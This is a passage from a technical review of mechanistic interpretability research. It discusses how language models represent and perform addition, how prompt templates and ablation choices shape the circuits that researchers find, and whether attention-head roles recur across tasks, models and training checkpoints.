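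A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the model represents last digits as ten evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and the training penalty is the total activity of the features. Four features could cover the whole circle, one each for up, down, left and right, but most points would need two of them, so the average penalty would be about 1.26. With ten features, one for each digit, every point needs only one, and the penalty is exactly 1. Training therefore favors the second solution, which looks like ten separate rules.

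Experiments with sparse autoencoders support this. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they reconstruct a model's activity instead of imitating its MLP blocks. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that on a simple circle, sparse autoencoders can slightly reduce their training loss by covering the circle with more features, each active less often. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that on real language models, sparse autoencoders split some parts of a curve very finely and cover others several times over. In artificial data, they recovered the original shapes by grouping features according to which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. Grouping features in a similar way might show whether Haiku's lookup features are pieces of a helix.

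In at least one case, the same model activity has been described both as a single curve and as a set of separate features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and the learned features divide that curve into segments.

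Shattering can't explain the results of Nikankin and colleagues, because they studied the model's own neurons rather than units learned by a tool. But neurons can also divide up a circle, as the 28 in Llama do. Both methods also tend to find what they are designed to find. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 counts as a heuristic in one study and as a wave with period 10 in the other. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but a rule for adding any two numbers only becomes visible across many prompts.

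*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic number representations, such as helices, are universal in language models, but that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in how usable that structure is. Finding a helix therefore doesn't show that a model can make good use of it. In models trained only on addition, the way the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether the periodic structure appears. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser determines which representation a model learns.

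### An experiment that could separate the two

Suppressing one feature at a time can't distinguish a collection of rules from a single rule that a tool has split into several features. If Haiku has a separate entry for 6 + 9, suppressing it should disrupt sums of that kind. The same sums also go wrong if the feature is a piece of a circle, because suppressing it pushes the model's activity off the circle at that point.

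A better test would fit a rotation to the original model's MLP output on some pairs of numbers, then replace the output on held-out pairs with the rotation's predictions. If the model has one rule, it should still add correctly after the replacement, and removing only the fitted part of the output should ruin its performance. If it has a collection of rules, the replacement should work for some groups of sums and fail for others.

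Small models come close to passing this test. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes models trained on modular addition, the remainder task that Schiffman also used. The models depended on five periodic components and still solved the task when the researchers kept only those components and the average MLP activity.

In the nearest equivalent test on a pretrained model, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to important neurons in GPT-J with fitted waves. This preserved about 75% of the performance that these neurons give with their real inputs. But each fit has 27 adjustable values, enough to imitate many patterns that Nikankin and colleagues would count as heuristics. The steering experiments by Feucht and colleagues are harder to explain by heuristics. They found the circles using only ordinary addition, then changed positions on them to control the model's answers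 about months, weekdays and hours. However, they had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal to get clear effects.

### Why small models find cleaner solutions

Transformers trained only on modular addition are the standard example of a clean algorithm inside a network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a one-layer model adds by rotation, as Schiffman's models do. On a single circle, if the answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores. The model therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds, and only 13 scores well on all of them. Even on this task, some one-layer models use a different method, called "Pizza", according to earlier work that Kantamneni and Tegmark cite.

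A model trained on a single task has nothing else to learn and can see a large share of all possible problems many times. Sums are a tiny part of the ordinary text a language model trains on, and partial knowledge of them lowers the training loss. If the next token is one of 100 equally likely numbers, the loss is log 100, or about 4.6. A rule that gets only the last digit right leaves ten candidates and reduces the loss to 2.3. So does a rule that only narrows the answer to a block of ten numbers. Together they reduce it to zero, and each lowers it by 2.3 whichever the model learns first. The model can therefore learn such rules one at a time, without having to find a complete method all at once.

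The way Pythia 6.9B learns arithmetic fits this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of the model from step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier mechanism. Nobody in these studies trained otherwise identical models on narrow and broad data to test whether breadth itself produces partial rules. Periodic number representations also appear in models trained on ordinary text, so broad training doesn't rule out regular structure.

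### Facts and bound entities

Models also sum partial evidence when they recall facts. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some attention heads promote things associated with the Colosseum, and others promote countries in general. Suppose the first group adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 3 to "Italy", "France" and every other country. "Italy" then leads by 3, which makes it about 20 times as probable as any other single answer, though neither group singles it out.

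Ameisen and colleagues later found the same arrangement with transcoder features, in a smaller model than Haiku. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from the name, promotes basketball and inhibits football. Suppressing the features in either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the features in the other path, so the paths seem to run in parallel.

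Retrieving information from the prompt can also involve several mechanisms. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie" and asked questions such as "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies with short lists had found that models rely on position. A model finds where the pair containing "pie" is in the list and retrieves the person at that position. In longer lists, position becomes unreliable for facts in the middle. Models then also use the word "pie" to find its partner, along with a third signal that points directly to "Ann".

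The researchers combined the three mechanisms in one formula, and its predictions agreed 95% with the models' output probabilities. The formula specifies how much each mechanism contributes in a given case, which the heuristics account of arithmetic does not. Without such weights, a list of rules can fit almost any answer the model gives.

### Whether a sum of heuristics is an algorithm

A model that applies a fixed set of rules, adds up the scores they give each answer and picks the highest total is following an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a definite procedure. The clean solution in one-layer models also has this form, since each circle raises the scores of some wrong answers and only the total is highest for the right one. Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" more narrowly, for a robust method that works on any numbers, like the column addition children learn. Experiments cannot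 settle the dispute if it is only about which definition to use.

One way researchers could test whether a model adds with a single algorithm or many separate rules is to count how many neurons it needs as they extend the task to more cases. A rotation uses the same few products for every pair of last digits, while a lookup table needs up to 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits doesn't matter. If the number of neurons keeps growing with the cases, the rules are probably separate.

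Mistakes are another source of evidence. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum one digit at a time from the left. They propose that for each digit, the model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute, as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the contribution to the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. If noise pushes the estimate below 1 or up to 2, the digit will be off by one.

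This predicts that errors will concentrate where the true value is close to a whole number, and they did. The prediction is much more specific than any from the heuristics account, though it applies to longer sums in a different model. The result doesn't rule out partial rules, because a heuristic for rough size would fail near the same boundaries.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a single procedure for addition, without access to its internals, by measuring how its accuracy changes as the numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a curve for how accuracy should fall with length if the procedure stays the same. The curve fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini Pro. It fitted all three when the prompt made them split each number into digits and follow prescribed steps. The researchers suspect that Pro normally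 switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers, but they had only its answers as evidence.

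## How the prompt template shapes the circuit found

Researchers find and test a circuit on one narrow set of prompts, usually made from a template, which is a fixed sentence frame whose slots they fill with different words. The circuit may therefore not explain how the model handles other prompts. For example, if a model adds short numbers one way and long numbers another, a circuit found on short sums won't explain the long ones.

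### What templates hold constant

The logit difference compares the scores of two tokens, so the right answer and the wrong one should each be a single token. Wang and colleagues therefore filled their IOI templates only with names, places and objects that GPT-2 reads as one token. This requirement leaves out longer names, which the model has to produce in several steps, and limits which models researchers can compare. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studies addition only in Llama 3.1 8B, because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

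Patching also needs a second prompt that matches the first position by position. In entity binding, one of the tasks Rai and colleagues used, the model reads which object is in which box, for example a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and should then complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". The second prompt has the same list, but its last sentence names a box that isn't in the list. The two runs are identical until the changed letter, so swapping a component's output at any earlier position changes nothing. The model may well link objects to boxes while it reads the list, but this comparison can't detect that.

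Averages need a template too. The fifth token may be a name in one sentence frame and a verb in another, so an average over both would mix grammatical roles. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged each head's output only over sentences from the same template. Suppose a head's output at one position on prompt *i* is

output_i = g + v_i

where g is the same for every prompt in the template and v_i depends on the words in the slots. Replacing the output with its average gives g plus the average of v. The ablation removes what distinguishes one prompt from another and leaves g intact.

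In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the information that stays constant across prompts might include the fact that a name should come next. When researchers run the 26-head circuit alone, the averaged outputs of the other 118 heads can still supply this information, and the published account doesn't explain where it comes from. The logit difference doesn't measure this contribution, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. Wang and colleagues knew that averaging preserves constant information, so they took their averages from sentences without a repeated name.

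Averaging can also remove too much. The average over IOI prompts combines objects such as "a drink", "the ball" and "the keys", which are meant to be interchangeable, but the choice of object affects how often the model fails. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts in which John gave "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 prompts with seven other objects. In other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93%. These figures count any output other than the right name as a failure, so they aren't comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported.

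### IOI sentences that should break the algorithm

The rule Wang and colleagues proposed, to discard the repeated name and output the other, works on their templates because exactly one name is repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) introduces sentences on which the rule should fail. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice. In another, "Mary" occurs three times. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model, but not on the circuit alone.

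| Sentences | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names occur twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of "Mary" hurt the full model much more than they hurt the circuit, whereas a circuit that explains the model should be hurt about as much. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the way researchers run a circuit on its own. The original sentences repeated only "John", so the circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces those heads' outputs with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated.

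In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". When the rest of the model is ablated to isolate the circuit, the head attends more than twice as strongly to "John". The name movers then avoid "John" and output "Mary", so the ablation itself leads the circuit to the correct answer. The original templates couldn't have exposed this, because the only repeated name in them is always the wrong answer.

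Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits for the new sentences and found the same 26 heads, with 10 added connections for the second mention of "Mary" and 10 more for the third. These circuits reached about 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference. They conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

That conclusion holds for the heads but not for the algorithm. When both names occur twice, discarding every repeated name would leave none, yet the model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. The order of the names seems to explain part of this. The model's logit difference was about 2.8 when "Mary" came first and 1.2 when "John" did, and previous-token head 2.2 attended about twice as strongly to whichever name came first. How the model otherwise chooses between two repeated names is still unknown.

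### Circuits for single prompts

The order of the names also matters in ordinary IOI sentences. The standard dataset mixes "When Mary and John" with "When John and Mary", so a circuit averaged over it would hide any difference between the two orders. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt.

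The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, it looks for the signals that made the head attend to a given token. A signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of the directions that the head's QK part reads. The method removes the strongest signals one at a time until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals. It needs only one run of the model and no matching prompt.

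The researchers traced prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language.

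GPT-2 small uses name mover 9.9 whether the answer is the first or second name, but the head receives very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the last word, and name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the answer is the first name, that signal can't identify it, and name mover 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

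This result and the one from Nainani and colleagues can therefore both be right. A study that lists only the heads will find one circuit for both name orders, but it will find two if it also records what passes between the heads.

The labels are less certain than the groups. A language model wrote and judged the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test for interpretability. Franco and colleagues also traced only prompts that the model being studied got right, and they don't trace what led an MLP block to write a signal. They did not run circuits from one group on prompts from the other, so the groups show a difference in the circuits' make-up rather than in what the circuits can do.

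### Testing a circuit on another template

Rai and colleagues ran that kind of test on four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and completing repeated sequences. They wrote 32 variants, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of names, the word order or the phrasing of a sum. For each variant they found a circuit from 600 prompts, always keeping the 5% of connections that scored highest, and tested it on 200 others. They then ran the circuit from variant *i* on the prompts of variant *j*:

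shortfall = faithfulness of *j*'s own circuit on *j* − faithfulness of *i*'s circuit on *j*

If the shortfall was larger than the noise in the measurements, they counted the transfer as a failure. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
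| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail both ways are the strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for variants of one task. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe it. Some of the failures may be small, because any shortfall above the noise counts.

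In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer between positions weakened steadily with the distance between them. This fits Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's finding that models combine several ways of looking up a fact in a list and rely on position to different degrees at different points in the list.

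A high faithfulness score does not reveal whether a dataset mixes tasks that use different circuits. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. The addition circuit in Llama had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two datasets scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

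This circuit is largely the two single-task circuits combined. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who assumed the mixture was one task would have a faithful circuit and look for a single algorithm in it.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. On mixtures of different tasks, this separated the tasks completely. It also largely separated the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, but only four of those pairs then produced circuits that clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants, which they wouldn't know for a new dataset.

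### Different circuits that do the same job

Rai and colleagues found circuits that fail on each other's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports circuits that look different but are interchangeable. In its copying task, the model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the training data.

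One study drew words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that followed the words' natural frequencies. It then ran an automated circuit search three times per word set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap (shared connections divided by all distinct connections in the two circuits) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Each band also had connections that appeared in no other band's circuits.

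Each band's own connections don't seem to be specialised for rare or common words, because adding them to the connections shared by all five sets helped every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others. Connections shared by at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Connections shared by all five recovered only 14% to 71% of it.

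The researchers also swapped internal values between prompts from different frequency bands. In the models above 70M, the output followed the swapped-in value at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They found one effect of frequency: models settle on rare words in later layers than common ones. They don't know why, but the delay doesn't require a separate circuit.

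A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed, and the connections specific to one band gave other bands 94–99% of the benefit they gave their own.

These results depend on how strictly the researchers isolate a circuit. Suppose component A sends its output to B and C, and the circuit contains only the connection from A to B. In an edge-level test, C receives A's output from the corrupted prompt. In a source-level test, both B and C receive A's normal output because A belongs to the circuit, so the test keeps connections that the search removed. For the connections shared by all five sets, testing at the source level instead of the edge level raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, enough to make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that most earlier studies tested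 circuits at the source level or something close to it.

Finding no difference is weak evidence if the method can't detect one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed a separate ablation test, in which removing attention heads damaged copying and removing MLP blocks damaged the memorised answers.

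The same search found a difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the result on word frequency more convincing, but two rules that researchers trained into a small model may be easier to separate than mechanisms that compete in a pretrained one.

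### What a transfer test can establish

The two studies don't contradict each other. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying task, but moving the object in question from first to eighth in a list changes which information is useful for finding it. Whether a new prompt brings in a new mechanism therefore depends on what changed. Comparing the circuits' connections is a poor way to tell. In the tests by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. It was noticeably lower, at 0.45, only for pairs that failed both ways.

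Running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative, but a circuit can score well for the wrong reason. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on sentences with two repeated names only because the ablation had removed the evidence against "Mary". The shortfall formula would count this as a successful transfer, since the original circuit scores 1.285 on these sentences, higher than the circuit found on them, which scores about 0.77. A score well above 1 should count against a circuit, as a low one does. The circuit for the mixture of addition and entity binding also does well on both tasks, though nothing suggests that the two tasks share a mechanism.

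A circuit's failure on new prompts can also mislead, because the model may still be using the same heads in the same roles. This happened with the original indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which didn't match the model on sentences with an extra "Mary", mainly because it lacked ten connections from that added name.

One-way transfer may only reflect differences in circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the rarer words' circuits being larger and containing most of what the others use. On subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Size can't explain the one-way cases that Rai and colleagues found, because all their circuits kept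 the same share of connections.

The copying circuits also keep or remove each connection at all token positions together, so the test would not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions. Like most others, the circuits from Rai and colleagues have to pass only on average, which can hide prompts where the circuit's output and the model's differ.

### Circuits and the model's mistakes

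GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name on IOI, so a circuit can match it on almost every prompt without reproducing any of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues found that the model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time, so the researchers measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong.

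When activations outside the circuit were replaced with averages, the circuit from Wang and colleagues made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Its faithfulness, by the usual formula, was 0.956. Three circuits found by automated methods matched the model on 97.3–99.1% of the prompts it got right and 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong, although the methods aimed to reproduce the model's output rather than the right answer.

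The replacement values also matter here. When Zhang and colleagues used values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the hand-built circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%. The gap isn't inevitable, since one automated circuit for the docstring task reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers.

Having few errors to learn from can't fully explain why errors are harder to reproduce, though it may contribute. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. Yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

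Errors also tend to occur when the model's choice is close, so a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, and in some cases the circuit no longer did better on right answers. On IOI, the gap remained for every circuit they tested.

To find out what the hand-built IOI circuit was missing, researchers added heads at particular token positions, choosing those that helped it reproduce the model's errors without losing many right answers. With 63 additions, the final version reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%,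 so the chosen additions did more than make the circuit wrong more often.

Much of the missing information came from the object, which serves as filler in the template. The added heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads. On some prompts, this changes what those heads pass to the name movers, which then copy the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. They replaced only the information that the added heads took from the object, using what those heads would have taken from "snack" instead. The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

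In a second route, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name movers attend to it less and a negative name mover attend to it more. Restoring only this change reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

It is still unclear which property of an object causes the mistake. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested one possible cause for "the keys", a learned feature for cryptographic keys that was highly active on those prompts and almost inactive on the rest. Removing the feature didn't improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of five random samples of prompts, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure.

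## Whether the same components recur across tasks, models and training

The claim that a circuit "generalises" can mean four different things:

- **Component:** one part of a model serves two tasks, as when a head that copies names also copies colours.
- **Role:** two models each contain a part that does the same job, such as an induction head, though perhaps in different places.
- **Algorithm:** two models solve a task by the same steps, whatever parts carry them out.
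- **Subspace:** two models hold the same information in a few directions of the residual stream, and researchers can translate between the two.

Evidence for one kind of recurrence, whether across tasks, models or training, is often weak evidence for the others. Circuits don't always transfer even between two wordings of one task, so each kind needs its own test.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

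The best-known case of a shared circuit comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They first reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, which they used because GPT-2 small did too badly on their second task. In that task, the model reads that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

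The IOI and coloured-objects circuits both start with duplicate-token and induction heads that detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and both end with mover heads that copy the answer. In between, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the repeated name, while the colour circuit uses content gatherers, like those in Chinchilla, to steer them towards the right object. Stopping three content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads made no difference.

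The two circuits, each made up of the top 2% of heads for its task, contained 32 distinct heads and shared 25 of them (78%). Not all circuits overlap this much, since those for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small have essentially no heads in common.

The inhibition heads were also active on the colour questions, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced three of them, plus a negative mover head, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. The rise is not very surprising, since the intervention itself supplied information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. When the researchers changed only the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Inhibition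 heads affect mover heads in the same way in the IOI circuit, so the two tasks seem to share a working connection between heads as well as the heads themselves.

### Consistency and specificity

Two circuits can also share a component because the model needs it for everything. To check for this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The circuits were for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

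For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every component mattered and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that made this cut in at least half of the examples. They then measured two things:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

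They did this with two fast, gradient-based estimates of importance, called EAP-IG and RelP:

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to their task. When circuits were found with EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for another task, even an unrelated one, did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task but share few neurons from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

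Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 23. With EAP-IG, the circuits in the Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these blocks, so two 23-component circuits made entirely of them would share at least 20, whatever the tasks. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using different parts of it.

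This can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks made up at most 41% of a circuit. Some attention heads are general-purpose too. Of the 17 components that appeared in all six of that model's circuits, 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attends to the start of the text. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a few "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen models, mostly in the first two layers. Removing these heads damages performance on every task, and a model without them kept answering various programming problems with the same function for testing prime numbers.

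Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on other tasks as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The result doesn't overturn the one from GPT-2 medium. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks can't account for the 78% overlap they found. But they didn't ablate the shared heads on unrelated tasks, so some of those 25 heads may be general-purpose.

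The amount of overlap also depends on what researchers count. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found little overlap, even between grammatical tasks. The study looked for important connections rather than components, which probably explains part of the difference, since two circuits can connect the same heads differently. Yet circuits for grammatical tasks worked better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks such as reasoning, so low overlap doesn't rule out a shared mechanism either.

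### Whether reuse is real economy

Li and Subramani acknowledge that reuse may be a strength of the model rather than a failure of the method. Training may favour general operations that a model can apply to many tasks, as it does with induction. If so, there is no reason to expect a separate circuit for each task, and the shared part is worth studying for its own sake. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which examines heads that make models reuse material from the prompt, offers some support. Searches on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets shared a core that also worked for other kinds of relation.

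The argument from economy requires the shared component to do the same job in both tasks, but sometimes the component does different jobs. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same facts about which of three points, A, B and C, have arrows between them. The model had to check for a path from A to C through B under one instruction, and for a direct arrow from A to C under the other.

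In one study, researchers slightly changed a head's output and measured how later heads responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, while its influence on another shrank to almost zero and changed sign. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they kept the written instruction the same but edited an early internal state so that the model read a different fact. The same heads then responded to different facts. Finding a head in two circuits therefore doesn't show what it does in either.

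### Roles that move between heads

A circuit may also depend on when training stopped. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

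Attention heads with familiar roles appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance.

The heads filling these roles then changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 lost its role in predicting the next item of a sequence, just as head 11.0 took on that role. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable. A list of head numbers from one checkpoint can therefore be wrong for a later one, even when the same roles are still present.

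Heads with the same role can also help with a task in one model and hurt in another. Tigges and colleagues, like Dahiya and Blondin, found that copy suppression heads in Pythia help with IOI by suppressing the repeated name, whereas those in GPT-2 small hurt performance. A negative mover head in GPT-2 medium helps in the same way as the Pythia heads.

All Pythia models were trained on the same data, which may explain why the roles appear at similar times. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights tests how much depends on chance. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 small GPT-style designs, with up to 50 training runs each. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads fell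 from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. Training with a form of weight decay made heads considerably more stable, and the residual stream varied less than the heads. The stability scores compare only where heads attend, so a high score doesn't guarantee that two heads play the same role. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for example, name movers and negative name movers attend to the same name but have opposite effects.

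### Successor heads

Successor heads are a clearer case of a recurring role, because they are defined partly by what they write. They turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". In the matrix Ê W_OV U, used earlier to test for copying and suppression, a successor head's large entries are one step off the diagonal, at the next item in the sequence.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, tested attention heads on numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the logit of the token's successor more than that of any other item of the same kind. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

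The heads also seem to read similar information. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found features that represent the last digit of an item's position in its sequence, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. A simple classifier trained to identify the last digit of numerals was also correct for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and number words. When the researchers removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head predicted "eighth".

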